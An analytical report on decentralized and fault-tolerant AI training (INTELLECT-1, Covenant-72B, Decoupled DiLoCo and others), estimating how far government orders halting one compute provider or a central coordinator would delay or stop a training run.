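The benchmark scores come from Lidin and colleagues, who tested all the models in the same way. MMLU questions have four possible answers, so a model that guesses scores about 25. The version of Nous Research's Consilience that they tested did no better than that, although Nous had used almost five times as much computation as Prime Intellect used for INTELLECT-1. Covenant-72B was the first of these models to match a large conventional model, though that model was nearly three years old. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter that Covenant-72B would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but was "a bit old fashioned" by 2026 (Clark, in *ImportAI 449*).

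"Open" in the table means that anyone with suitable machines could join without approval. For Covenant-72B, that required at least eight Nvidia B200s, data-center chips well beyond what a hobbyist would own. An average of about 17 participants contributed to each merge. Clark put the total at perhaps 160 chips, compared with tens or hundreds of thousands for a frontier model.

Covenant-72B lost little training time to communication over the internet. Each participant trained for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, on a connection that could upload at 110 megabits per second, so the chips were busy about 94 percent of the time. The figure for INTELLECT-1, a model one-seventh the size, was 82 percent. But Lidin and colleagues had to extend Covenant-72B's training schedule because fewer participants took part than they had planned for.

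Pluralis-8B was trained on hardware that private individuals own. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model's layers were divided into seven stages. Each contributed machine, usually one with a consumer graphics card, held one whole stage, and several machines held copies of the same stage. Although contributors joined 669 times and left 607 times over 40 days, the model's final loss was close to that of a centralized run.

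The scale is modest, however. The network processed about 170,000 tokens per second, at 63 percent of the efficiency of H100 chips in a data center. By those figures, about 26 H100s in one room could have matched that speed. A company could rent that many without attracting much notice, so a government worried about models of this size would have difficulties even if nobody trained over the internet.

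### Are the open runs catching up?

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralized runs had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1,000 times less than went into the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. The computation used in decentralized runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year by Epoch AI's calculation, while frontier runs had been growing about fivefold a year. If both rates held, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year and close in about five years, or five and a half by Epoch AI's estimate.

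The 20-fold annual rate may overstate current growth. At that rate, a 600,000-fold increase takes about four and a half years, but the period from 2020 to the end of 2025 is longer. Over five full years, the same increase comes to about 14-fold a year.

The runs of 2026 suggest even slower growth. Twenty-fold growth from the top of Epoch AI's range would have produced a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of the year. Covenant-72B, which Lidin and colleagues described in March as the largest so far, used about 4.8 × 10²³, which was already within Epoch AI's range. That is eight times as much computation as INTELLECT-1 used some 15 months earlier, or growth of about fivefold a year. Pluralis-8B came later and used far less. A few runs are not enough to establish a trend, and someone may be training a larger model now. But by these figures, the open runs have only kept pace with the frontier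 since late 2024. If frontier runs have continued to grow fivefold a year since Epoch AI wrote, the gap is now several thousandfold.

Epoch AI also estimated the computing power of the largest active network, Templar, which trained Covenant-72B, at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 300 times less than Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta. The Covenant-72B run was slower. Its 20 participants processed about 236 million tokens in each round of about 21 minutes, which works out to 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. That is closer to 4,000 times less than the Atlanta site, although the Atlanta figure is theoretical and a real run there might also fall short of it.

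Better methods could make larger open runs possible. Epoch AI calculated that with stronger compression, INTELLECT-1's connections could have supported a model eight times as large and about 64 times as much computation, because developers normally train larger models on more text. Covenant-72B has since confirmed the estimate of model size, with a model 7.2 times as large as INTELLECT-1. Its developers used only slightly more text, so total computation rose eightfold rather than 64-fold. Training on more text would have required more machines or more time.

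The main uncertainty is how many machines such projects can attract. In principle there are plenty: Epoch AI counted about 15.7 million H100 equivalents worldwide in late 2025, and even the largest site held less than 2 percent of them. To estimate how many a network might realistically gather, it used two precedents:

- Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second at its peak. A hundred days at that speed would give about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, similar to GPT-4 or the largest Llama 3 and about 40 times the total for Covenant-72B.
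- The machines that maintain Bitcoin represent an investment of about $30 billion. The same money would buy roughly a gigawatt of AI data centers, enough for a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which would have been a frontier run in late 2025.

The Bitcoin comparison is more generous than the Folding@home one, but probably less realistic. Bitcoin pays its participants in a currency they can sell immediately, while a training network has to pay them from the expected value of a model, or in a token whose price depends on that value. Folding@home relied on goodwill, and volunteers would have to sustain its record peak speed for more than three months to complete the training run in Epoch AI's example.

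Epoch AI concluded that decentralized runs could grow 50- to 5,000-fold, that rapid growth might last another three to six years, and that these runs would not catch up with the frontier this decade. If they grew 20-fold a year, as Epoch AI assumed, they would reach even the upper limit in less than three years. By then, frontier runs growing fivefold a year would be around 100 times as large as in December 2025 and would still use about 20 times as much computation as the Bitcoin-sized run. The forecast that decentralized runs will stay behind therefore holds even at the assumed growth rate.

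Decentralized runs may still matter to governments. Better training methods and cheaper chips let developers train a more capable model with the same computation each year. Epoch AI points out that decentralized projects limit which models a government can regulate through large data centers. A government trying to suspend training of a model as small as Covenant-72B would already have to deal with dozens of independent participants, whereas for the largest models it would, for now, deal with a few very large companies.

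## Does halting one provider's share stop the run?

An order to provider A would usually slow the run without ending it. B, C and D might pause for anywhere from a few seconds to a few hours before continuing, depending on how closely their machines work with A's. The run would stop if the model's layers were divided among the providers, because the others cannot train without A's layers.

Most of the evidence comes from hardware failures. Chips fail so often in large runs that developers have had to write software that can handle missing machines. That software handles a machine that a provider has switched off under an order much as it handles a broken one.

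### Tightly coupled runs

In ordinary data parallelism, the replicas wait for one another at every step, so if A's machines disappear, the others stop almost at once.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes what normally happens next at Meta. The software ends the job on every machine, replaces the broken ones, reconnects all the chips and loads the last checkpoint. On about 32,000 chips this takes little time, and one regular job of that size spent 95 to 97 percent of its time training. On 100,000 chips, Meta expects a failure every 18 minutes and needs up to 10 minutes to recover from each. Reconnecting the chips alone takes about 200 seconds, compared with 17 seconds for 16,000 chips. A 10-minute recovery leaves eight minutes in every 18 for training, or 44 percent.

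A suspension order interrupts the run only once, so it would waste far less time. In Meta's system, a step takes about 20 seconds and the chips save a checkpoint every 100 steps, so losing A without warning would destroy at most 33 minutes of work. Developers can also save more often. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* estimates that checkpoints and recovery took about 2.1 percent of the training time of Llama 3.1 405B, assuming a checkpoint every four minutes.

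The harder problem is that nobody replaces A's machines. Software that waits for healthy replacements would wait until the order expired, so engineers would have to restart the job with settings for fewer machines. They can do this without going back to a checkpoint if the remaining machines still hold a complete copy of the weights. *Tenplex* (2023) describes a test on 16 chips, with two replicas of a model on eight chips each. When four or eight chips failed, one replica survived and training continued from the current step. With eight chips gone, recovery took 5 percent as long as returning to the checkpoint would have. When 12 failed, no complete replica was left, and training had to restart from the last checkpoint.

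The effect of closing one building depends on where the developer puts each replica. Meta divided Llama 4's weights among chips in different buildings, so closing one building could have left the others with an incomplete model. In the newer design that Salpekar and colleagues describe, each replica stays within one building, so closing a building would remove some whole replicas and leave the rest intact.

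### Runs that shrink automatically

Some developers now use elastic training, in which the software drops failed machines and continues with the rest instead of stopping the whole job. Google used it to train Gemini 2.5 with synchronous data parallelism on groups of 8,960 chips in several data centers, according to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026).

*Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that hardware failures interrupted that run several times an hour. Each time, the software removed a "slice" of chips and resumed training within tens of seconds, instead of waiting ten minutes or more for replacements. The run then continued at about 97 percent of its normal speed until the slice recovered. Over the whole run, the chips spent 93.4 percent of the time computing. About half of the remaining time went to these automatic adjustments, and the other half to rare cases in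 which they failed.

A slice was presumably about 3 percent of the machines, since losing one slowed training by about 3 percent. Provider A has 40 percent. Software that handles the loss of a slice several times an hour might not handle a loss more than ten times as large, and engineers might have to restart the job themselves.

Meta's elastic system divides a run into 10 to 20 replicas of several thousand chips each. When a chip stops responding for 60 seconds, the system takes that chip's replica offline and the others keep training. After repairs, the replica copies the current weights from a healthy one and contributes a gradient of zero for the step it missed, so it ends up with the same weights as the others.

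Salpekar and colleagues tested recovery on 98,000 chips. The pause after a failure fell from ten minutes to three, and the share of time spent training rose from 44 to 80 percent. The averaging works with any number of replicas, but the test covered replicas that fail one at a time. In a run with 15 such replicas, provider A would host six, so halting its share would remove six at once.

### Decoupled DiLoCo

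In the original DiLoCo, replicas still wait for one another at each merge. If A disappeared, B, C and D would finish their current round and then sit idle, unless the software had a rule for leaving A out. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo has such a rule.

Each replica trains on its own group of machines, which Google calls a learner. The learners share no chips and do not wait for one another. After every step, each sends a short progress report to the syncer, a separate program that holds the shared weights and merges the learners' changes. (What happens if an order reaches the syncer is a separate problem.) As in Streaming DiLoCo, the syncer merges one fragment of the model at a time. In Google's experiments the model had 24 fragments and the syncer merged one at every step, so each fragment's turn came every 24 steps. A merge works as follows:

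1. The syncer waits until at least K of the M learners have reported. K is the quorum.
2. If there is time, it waits a little longer so that slower learners can take part. This extra wait is the grace window.
3. It fetches the fragment from each learner that reported and calculates how much that learner's change should count.
4. It gives absent learners a weight of zero, combines the other changes and updates the shared fragment.
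5. It sends the new fragment to the learners, which replace their own version and keep training.

The weight in step 3 depends on how much text the learner has processed since it last received this fragment, and in how many steps:

w = tokens × (tokens / steps)

Suppose providers A, B, C and D each run one learner, take the same number of steps, and process text in the ratio 40:30:20:10. Their weights are then in the ratio 16:9:4:1, so A has 53 percent of the influence on each merge and B has 30 percent. When A's machines shut down, its weight drops to zero. B's share rises to 64 percent, C's to 29 percent and D's to 7 percent, and the next merge goes ahead.

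The grace window adds no training time because the learners continue training while they wait for the merged fragment. Google allowed two training steps for each merge, so if a step takes 10 seconds, the syncer has 20. If it needs four seconds to reach the quorum and eight to merge, it can use most of the remaining eight to wait for late learners.

The effect of an order to A depends on the quorum, K, which the developer chooses. With K at 4, every merge would wait for A. With K at 3, the run could continue without A but could not lose anyone else. Google set K to 1 in most of its experiments, so training could continue with a single learner. A government could not rely on a high K to stop a run, because the developer could lower it and restart.

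A low quorum alone makes the model worse. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* describes a test with a model of 2 billion weights and eight learners, on two kinds of chip that ran at different speeds:

| Quorum | Grace window | Goodput | Average text score | Average image score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | No | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| 1 | No | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| 1 | Yes | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

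Goodput is the share of the machines' time that goes into useful training. Without the grace window, the syncer often merged one learner's changes at a time, and the scores fell. The model trained with the window was about as good as when every merge waited for all eight learners.

### A million simulated chips

The researchers had only about a thousand chips for these experiments but wanted to test how the method would handle the failure rate of a far larger cluster. They assumed that each chip fails once a year on average, so in a cluster of 1.2 million chips, one would fail every 26 seconds. A program generated a schedule of random failures and repair times, which the real training runs followed. When a simulated chip failed, its slice dropped out temporarily and the batch of training data shrank accordingly.

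The table shows results for different numbers of learners. The last column gives the share of time when at least part of the cluster was training.

| Method | Goodput, 150,000 chips | Goodput, 1.2 million chips | Goodput, 2.4 million chips | Time with some training, 1.2 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 72% | 27% | 18% | 27% |
| Elastic data parallelism | 88% | 58% | 40% | 59% |
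| 2 learners | 94% | 70% | 54% | 90% |
| 4 learners | 96% | 82% | 73% | 99% |
| 8 learners | 98% | 88% | 80% | 100% |
| 16 learners | 99% | 93% | 86% | 100% |

More learners help because a failure interrupts only the learner where it happens. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the method, compares the 88 percent for eight learners with the 27 percent for non-elastic data parallelism. The 58 percent for elastic data parallelism is a fairer comparison, since Google had already used elastic training for Gemini 2.5.

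The failures had little effect on model quality. With eight learners and a failure rate matching that of 1.2 million chips, a model of 5 billion weights trained with Decoupled DiLoCo on 1 trillion tokens had an average text score of 69.8, the same as without failures. Elastic data parallelism scored 69.7 with the same failures. On images, Decoupled DiLoCo scored 58.6 and elastic data parallelism scored 59.4. A mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, scored 68.4 on text after training with the failures, the same as one trained by data parallelism without failures.

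After the same further training, the 5-billion-weight Decoupled DiLoCo model that had been through the failures scored 18.3 on a knowledge test and 28.7 in mathematics. A model trained by data parallelism without failures scored 21.4 and 23.8. The failures probably did not cause the gap in knowledge scores, because a Decoupled DiLoCo model trained without them scored 18.6.

These models are small, and even the team's largest had only 12 billion weights. The team trained it with eight learners across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. This was more than 20 times faster than data parallelism over the same kind of connection. The goodput figures for a million chips were modeled for a cluster that nobody has built, while the test scores come from real training on about a thousandth as many chips.

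### Machines that left INTELLECT-1

Thirty contributors lent machines to the INTELLECT-1 training run over 42 days. The run began with four machines and peaked at 14, gaining and losing machines as contributors joined and left.

Jaghouar and colleagues had each machine send a "heartbeat" signal to a central record every two seconds. The system removed a machine from the group if it sent nothing for six seconds, or at once if it sent a "deathrattle" signal to show it was leaving on purpose. If a machine dropped out without warning during a merge, the others repeated the merge without it. New machines copied the current weights from another participant, which took 30 to 60 minutes. The others paused during the copying because letting new machines join without a pause had caused small jumps in the loss.

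This worked for gradual changes. Then four of the 12 active machines dropped out at once. Jaghouar and colleagues observed that a loss of this size could make training unstable, and chose to resume from a checkpoint. They lost the work done since that checkpoint, but the run went on to complete its trillion tokens.

The four machines were a third of the total, close to A's 40 percent, so this case is probably the best guide to what the developer in the example should expect. The automatic system might not be enough, and someone might have to restart the run by hand. An order could be easier to handle than a crash, because a provider that has a few hours to comply can warn the developer, who can then save a checkpoint and remove A between merges.

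### From brief failures to a lasting order

In the simulation, chips failed at random and each broken chip removed its slice from the run only briefly, so the missing slices were scattered among the learners. A suspension order would remove 40 percent of the machines at once, possibly for good. High goodput under random failures does not show that a run would survive that loss, but two other experiments come closer to testing it.

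In the original DiLoCo study, Douillard and colleagues trained a model with eight replicas for the first half of the run and four for the second. It ended up about as good as a model trained with four replicas first and eight later. Results were also similar between a run that gradually went from eight replicas to one and a run that went from one to eight. Model quality depended on the total amount of computation and hardly at all on when the machines were available. The first run permanently lost half its machines, a larger loss than A's, but no model in the study had more than 400 million weights.

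*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports the other experiment, on a 2-billion-weight model. Four learners trained throughout, and up to 12 more joined and left to imitate a data center with spare chips at night. Each time the 12 left, the run lost three-quarters of its learners. The final text score was 60.7, compared with 60.6 for four learners alone, and the loss was 0.23 percent higher. These departures were planned and the learners later came back, so they resemble a suspension order given with notice more than a sudden shutdown.

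No published experiment has permanently removed 40 percent of the machines from a frontier run, but there is reason to expect that such a run could continue. Once the developer restarts B, C and D from a checkpoint, they are carrying out an ordinary training run with fewer machines. The restart discards the work affected by A's sudden departure, along with any instability it caused. The developer needs a checkpoint stored somewhere other than A, and enough memory at the other sites to hold the model. With DiLoCo, those sites already have enough memory because every replica holds all the weights.

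### How long the run would take

By day 40, the developer has finished 40 of the 100 days of work. The other 60 now go at 60 percent of the planned speed and take 60 / 0.6 = 100 days. The run ends on day 140, 40 days late. In general, if a run should last T days and a provider with a share s of the computing power stops on day t:

delay = (T − t) × s / (1 − s)

The table gives the delay in days for each provider, if the order is permanent and the developer finds no other machines.

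| Provider halted | Order on day 10 | Order on day 40 | Order on day 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (40%) | 60 | 40 | 13 |
| B (30%) | 39 | 26 | 9 |
| C (20%) | 23 | 15 | 5 |
| D (10%) | 10 | 7 | 2 |

An order delays the run most when it comes early and applies to a large provider. The delay rises faster than the halted share. If the government stopped both A and B on day 40, the run would finish on day 240. If it stopped A, B and C, D alone would not finish until day 640, by which time the model would probably be out of date. An order that covers most of the computing power can therefore stop a run in practice, even if one site continues.

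A short order has less effect. If provider A stops for 30 days and then returns, the run loses 40 percent of 30 days' work and finishes 12 days late. An order that stopped all four providers for 30 days would delay the run by the full 30 days.

This arithmetic assumes that speed falls in proportion to the number of machines. The experiment with temporary learners, which were available for half of the computation in each run, supports the assumption. If twice as many learners work twice as fast, doubling them for half of the work should cut the total time to 75 percent, and quadrupling them should cut it to 62.5 percent. The researchers reported 75 and 62 percent, which is so close that they may have calculated the times instead of measuring them. Data parallelism gained much less from the extra machines, and took 80 percent of the original time even with four times as many.

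Time and learning may correspond less closely at the start of a run. *OpenDiLoCo* (2024) found that eight DiLoCo replicas produced a better final model than fewer replicas, but did not speed up early learning as data parallelism would. An order in the first few days might therefore set the model back less than the table suggests.

The developer could also stop on day 100 rather than accept a delay. By then the run would have completed 40 + 36 = 76 percent of the planned computation. The formula Charles and colleagues fitted to their DiLoCo runs implies the loss would be only about 1.4 percent higher.

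Finishing early is easier with some training schedules than with others. Developers normally shrink the adjustments to the weights toward the end of a run, and a schedule written for 140 days would not reach that phase by day 100. For INTELLECT-1, Jaghouar and colleagues kept the size of the adjustments constant until the last 20 percent of training. They chose this partly because they did not know how many machines contributors would lend, and it let them decide late how much text to use. A developer who expected an order could use the same kind of schedule.

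### Smaller batches and missing data

Without A, each batch contains 40 percent less text, so the average gradient is noisier. A common remedy is to scale the adjustments with the square root of the batch size. The square root of 0.6 is about 0.77, so the developer would make the adjustments about 23 percent smaller.

In a smaller test on 256 chips, Salpekar and colleagues studied how failures affect the model. The changes in batch size caused some variation during training, which the square-root correction smoothed, but no significant harm to the final model. Google's runs with simulated failures also used smaller batches whenever chips were missing, with little effect on the scores. Neither test kept the batch 40 percent smaller for most of a run.

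With smaller batches, B, C and D would also need 1.67 times as many steps to get through the remaining text. If the software stops after a fixed number of steps, the run will end near day 100 with a quarter less training than planned, so the developer may have to raise the limit.

Halting A's share would also affect the training data, because each replica normally reads its own part. Meta's system records where a failed replica stopped so that it can resume without skipping or repeating text. If the order were permanent, the text A had not yet read would never be used. This would hardly matter if every provider had a random sample of the same material, but if A had most of the computer code, the finished model might be noticeably worse at programming.

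The experiments do not show how serious this would be, because Douillard and colleagues did not test losing replicas that train on different kinds of text. DiLoCo coped well with such replicas when all of them stayed to the end. In the runs that lost replicas, every replica trained on the same mix of text.

The developer can avoid losing provider A's share of the data by keeping a second copy. A trillion tokens of text take up roughly 4 terabytes, which a 1-gigabit-per-second link can carry in about nine hours. If A were halted, providers B, C and D could divide up the text it had not yet trained on.

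### When one provider holds some of the layers

If the developer has divided the model's layers among the providers, an order to A can stop all four. Suppose A holds 40 percent of the layers and nobody else has a copy. B, C and D then cannot calculate a prediction or a gradient.

Developers often give the same group of layers to several machines. If one of those machines keeps running, a new machine can copy the layers from it. But Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *All is Not Lost*, point out that a developer would probably rent all the machines for one group in the same place, because those machines have to exchange updates with one another. A single provider could then hold every copy of those layers.

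There are three ways to recover the missing layers:

- **A checkpoint.** The developer loads the layers from storage outside A and loses the work done since the last save. Blagoev and colleagues put a checkpoint of a 70-billion-weight model, with its training state, at roughly 700 gigabytes. At 500 megabytes per second, saving it takes about 23 minutes, which limits how often the developer can do so.
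- **Duplicate work.** Each machine also stores the next group of layers and does part of its computation. Nothing is lost when one group disappears, but the extra work slows the run all the time. The method fails if two neighboring groups disappear together.
- **An approximation.** Blagoev and colleagues fill the gap with an average of the groups on either side, and give more weight to the one that is still changing faster. The model gets worse for a while and then recovers. This also fails if two neighboring groups disappear.

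They tested the approximation on models of 124 million to 1.5 billion weights, in which each group of layers had a 5, 10 or 16 percent chance of failing each hour. At the two lower rates, training finished up to 12 percent sooner than with duplicate work. But A, with 40 percent of the layers, would probably hold several neighboring groups, and if it halted, they could be restored only from a checkpoint.

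B, C and D would also have to hold A's layers. On average, each would hold two-thirds more of the model than before, and machines chosen because they had little memory might not have room. If the layers do not fit, the developer would have to find other machines or leave the run stopped. If they do fit, training resumes at 60 percent of the planned speed at best, and the run again ends on day 140 or later.

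A developer can guard against this by placing copies of every group with different owners, as in the Pluralis-8B run.

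## Is there any part of the system whose loss stops every site?

Spreading copies of the weights among several owners is of little use if every site still depends on one program, account or company. If provider A in the four-provider example hosted the program that merges the sites' results, halting A would remove more than 40 percent of the machines. Each of the four systems below has at least one such central component. Losing that component would stop or disrupt training at every site, but in most cases the developer could probably rebuild it within hours or days.

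### Decoupled DiLoCo's syncer

The syncer, which merges the learners' changes, holds the shared weights and the outer optimizer's momentum. It needs no AI accelerators. Google ran it on ordinary processors, split into as many parts, or shards, as there were learners. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports that it needs much less memory and computing power than any learner. For the paper's model of 9 billion weights, the weights and momentum would take up 72 gigabytes at 32 bits per number, which fits in the memory of one large server.

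Google hosted all of this itself. A developer who rents from several providers could put the syncer with any of them, or with a company that rents out only ordinary servers. An order that covered AI chips would not apply to that company.

If the syncer disappeared, the learners would keep training, because they never wait for it. But their copies of the model would diverge, and the run would gradually turn into several smaller ones. They would also have no signal to finish, because the syncer counts the merged steps. A short interruption would probably do little harm. In the original DiLoCo tests, a small model lost little quality when its replicas merged only every 1,000 steps, which at 10 seconds a step is nearly three hours.

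The developer could restart the syncer from a checkpoint, which Google keeps as a fallback for extreme failures. At regular intervals the syncer saves its state and adds a marker to its messages. Each learner saves its state when the marker arrives, so the saved states are consistent with each other. A new syncer could presumably also copy the weights from a learner, as learners do from one another after a long absence. It would lose only the momentum, which would build up again over later merges.

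The shards may create another dependence. When a learner drops out, its shard stays up and joins the merge with a weight of zero. Google simulated failures of the learners' chips, not of the shards. If provider A hosted both a learner and its shard, an order could remove both, and the developer might have to restart the syncer without A.

### INTELLECT-1's key-value store and private network

INTELLECT-1's machines averaged their updates among themselves, without a syncer, but they relied on a central master key-value store, a small shared database that tracked their heartbeat signals. Prime Intellect presumably hosted it.

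The machines trained alone for about 38 minutes between merges, so without the store they could probably have finished the current round. After that, they would have had no reliable way to agree on which machines should join the merge. Even small disagreements about the participants caused trouble. Jaghouar and colleagues ran a separate store for each group of chips that held the same part of the model. If a failure reached only some of the groups, programs on the same machine could end up with different lists of participants.

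The machines also communicated through a private network from Tailscale, a company that sells such networks. Prime Intellect needed one because its communication software could only reach machines at private addresses. If Tailscale had closed the account, the machines at every site would eventually have lost contact with one another.

But the service was mainly a convenience. Jaghouar and colleagues found that it slowed traffic between continents, and thought that software using public internet addresses, which they had already begun to write, would work better. Tailscale builds its service on WireGuard, a freely available protocol, so the team could probably have set up a substitute within a day. Every participating machine held the whole model, and the developer could recreate anything in the store or the network.

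### INTELLECT-2's training cluster

In the INTELLECT-2 training run, only the central cluster could update the model's weights. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how community machines generated attempts at mathematics and programming problems, and trusted validators checked the attempts before the trusted cluster trained on them.

Losing the training cluster would have immediately stopped updates to the weights, although it supplied only about 18 percent of the computing power used to generate attempts and update the weights. The community machines supplied the other 82 percent, but they were replaceable. Each one queried a server to find which step still needed attempts, generated some and uploaded them. If a machine left, the next batch took longer to fill.

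Three other central services supported the run:

- Relay servers passed new weights from the training cluster to the community machines. Each version was 62 gigabytes and took an average of 14 minutes to reach them all. Without the relays, the community machines would have gone on using old weights. Smaller tests found no harm from attempts up to four steps out of date, so training could have continued for a short time.
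- A discovery service kept a list of machines that wanted to join.
- An orchestrator invited those machines, gave them tasks and checked that they were still running.

Jaghouar and colleagues hosted the orchestrator and the discovery service on one group of servers, protected by the internet company Cloudflare. They call these two services potential single points of failure and plan to replace them with a peer-to-peer directory. They rejected peer-to-peer transfers for the weights because contributors would have seen one another's internet addresses, which would have made attacks easier.

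The training cluster would have been only slightly harder to replace than INTELLECT-1's store. The relays and the community machines all had recent weights. During training, the weights, gradients and optimizer state usually take about 16 bytes of memory per weight, or 512 gigabytes for this model. A few eight-chip servers would have been enough to resume training, perhaps more slowly. The developer would also have needed a checkpoint of the optimizer state or would have had to rebuild it.

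For a much larger run, this would be a serious obstacle. If a developer used 100,000 chips and divided the work in the same proportion, the training cluster would need about 18,000 chips linked by fast connections. Few providers could supply that many at short notice.

### Covenant-72B's validator, storage and blockchain

The company Covenant AI organized the permissionless Covenant-72B run on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people in tokens for AI work. Bittensor has many subnets, each with its own task, and this run used Subnet 3.

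A program called the validator decided whose work counted. Each round went as follows:

1. Every participant trained a full copy of the model for 20 minutes and uploaded its compressed changes to its own storage space at Cloudflare.
2. The validator made quick checks on all the submissions, for example to see whether a participant's copy still matched the shared model.
3. It tested some submissions more closely by applying them to the model and measuring how much the prediction error fell on a small sample of text.
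4. It compared the improvement on text it had assigned to the participant with the improvement on other text. If the submission helped more on the other text, the participant had probably copied someone else's work and received a negative score.
5. It selected up to 20 submissions. All participants downloaded them and made the same update, so they again had identical models.

At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run. Lidin and colleagues counted blockchain identities, which can change owners, so the true number of participants may be higher. On average, 24.4 participants submitted work in each round and the validator used 16.9 submissions. Covenant AI set the rewards so that there would always be slightly more active participants than places, and reserves quickly replaced those who left. The average number of submissions used stayed below 20 partly because some failed the checks.

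An order to one participant would therefore have achieved little. If a government had cut off three of the 17, three others might have replaced them in the next round.

Cutting off the validator, which Covenant AI presumably ran, would have had much more effect. Without it, the participants would not have known which changes to merge, and progress on the shared model would have stopped within about 20 minutes. A replacement validator would have lacked the record of past scores, but every participant would still have had the model.

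Training also depended on Cloudflare, a US company. All the updates passed through its storage, so an order to Cloudflare alone could have stopped participants in every country from exchanging them. Covenant AI kept the training text in online storage too, though participants downloaded their portions in advance. Many companies sell similar storage, and Covenant AI could have switched to another provider after changing the software and copying the text.

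The Bittensor blockchain had no single host, because many computers kept copies of it. But it registered and paid the participants. Without it, the software might have kept working for a while, though people who had joined for the money would have had little reason to stay.

Covenant AI also made all the main decisions. It chose the model and the training text, wrote the training software, and changed the settings during the run. When progress slowed near the end, it reduced the size of each merged update by 35 percent. "Permissionless" referred only to who could contribute machines. An order to Covenant AI would probably have done more to stop the run than orders to a dozen participants.

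### Covenant AI's break with Bittensor

On April 9, 2026, soon after the Covenant-72B report appeared, Covenant AI announced that it was leaving Bittensor. Its founder, Sam Dare, called the promise that no single entity controlled the network "a lie". According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), three people jointly approve upgrades to the network's software. Dare claimed that Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves controlled this group in practice and made changes whenever he liked.

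Dare also accused Steeves of acting against Covenant AI by suspending emissions (the new tokens that pay for work on a subnet), taking away the company's power to moderate its own discussion channels, withdrawing support for its subnet infrastructure, and conspicuously selling tokens during disputes to pressure it.

Steeves denied this the next day, writing, "I do not have the ability to suspend emissions," according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He said he had sold some of his tokens in Covenant AI's three subnets because the subnets were not running and were destroying nearly all their rewards. The sales came to less than 1 percent of what he had invested in Dare's teams. Steeves admitted that he had temporarily removed Dare's ability to delete posts that Steeves described as honest criticism, but said he later restored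 it. He said he did not understand the complaint about infrastructure, and he did not respond to the claim that he controlled the three-person group.

TAO Daily's *Subnet Owners Respond to the Covenant Exit* describes many statements in which other subnet owners, including prominent developers, rejected Dare's account and said they would stay on the network.

It is unclear from the published accounts who controls Bittensor's upgrades. But even by Steeves's account, a large investor can reduce a subnet's income by selling tokens, without any special powers. He said that his sales had changed the subnets' emissions in the same way that anyone's trades would. Bittensor's main token also fell by about 15 percent within two hours of Dare's announcement, so anyone who received tokens linked to it earned less for the same work.

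For a suspension order, the existence of the three-person group matters more than whether one member dominates it. A court that wanted to change how Bittensor operates could name all three people, but they might not all be in its country, and they might refuse to comply.

Covenant AI had already finished training the model, so the dispute did not test whether anyone could stop a run in progress. It did show that the developer and the network could separate. Covenant AI said it would continue decentralized training elsewhere. Steeves predicted that its old subnets would run "headless", without an owner, and proposed rules that would let investors hand a subnet to a new team. If that works, an order to the original developer might not end a subnet's work.

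### Central components that are easy to replace

A component can be central without being hard to replace. The table gives rough estimates of how long the developer would take to rebuild each component if free to do so. These estimates are inferred from the designs, not measured.

| Component | What a replacement needs | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| Decoupled DiLoCo: syncer | Ordinary servers and a checkpoint or a learner's weights | Hours |
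| INTELLECT-1: key-value store | One small server and a restart | Hours |
| INTELLECT-1: private network | Another network service, or software for public addresses | Up to a day |
| INTELLECT-2: training cluster | Several chip servers and recent weights | Days, or longer for a large model |
| Covenant-72B: validator | The scoring software and a machine able to run the model | Hours to a day |
| Covenant-72B: storage | Space at another company and new addresses | Days |
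| Covenant-72B: blockchain | Another way to register and pay participants | Weeks, or never if they leave |

The delays are short because the most valuable thing in a run, the partly trained model, is stored in many places. In INTELLECT-1, Covenant-72B and Decoupled DiLoCo, every replica holds all the weights. Losing the coordinator delays the run by the time needed to set up another one and redo any work the restart discards.

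Some things are hard to replace even though they don't coordinate anything. Examples include a large supply of chips with fast connections and, if a developer divides a model's layers among sites, the last copy of one group of layers. The developer's staff may also be hard to replace, since people had to intervene when INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B had problems.

An order against a syncer or validator alone would therefore gain a government hours or days, unless it also stopped the developer from starting a replacement. That might be enough for a short suspension, and the government could use the time to find the other sites.

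### Peer-to-peer averaging

A run can also merge its replicas without a central program or list. The best-known method, *Moshpit SGD* (Ryabinin, Gorbunov and colleagues, 2021), is designed for unreliable machines. Participants form small groups, average their weights within each group, then form different groups and average again.

Suppose nine participants hold the values 1 to 9 for one weight. In the first round they form the groups (1, 2, 3), (4, 5, 6) and (7, 8, 9), whose averages are 2, 5 and 8. In the second round, each new group contains one participant from each old group. Every group now averages 2, 5 and 8, so all nine participants end up with 5, the average of the original values. In general, Mᵈ participants in groups of M reach the exact average in d rounds.

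Participants find their groups through a distributed hash table, a directory split across their own machines. Each participant computes a key from its position in earlier rounds, adds its address under that key and looks up the other participants listed there. The keys ensure that participants who have just shared a group join different groups in the next round.

If a machine fails, only its current group misses a round. The averages are then no longer exact, but they still converge. For a simpler version in which N participants form r groups at random, Ryabinin and colleagues proved that each round multiplies the expected disagreement (the average squared distance from the true mean) by

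(r − 1)/N + r/N²

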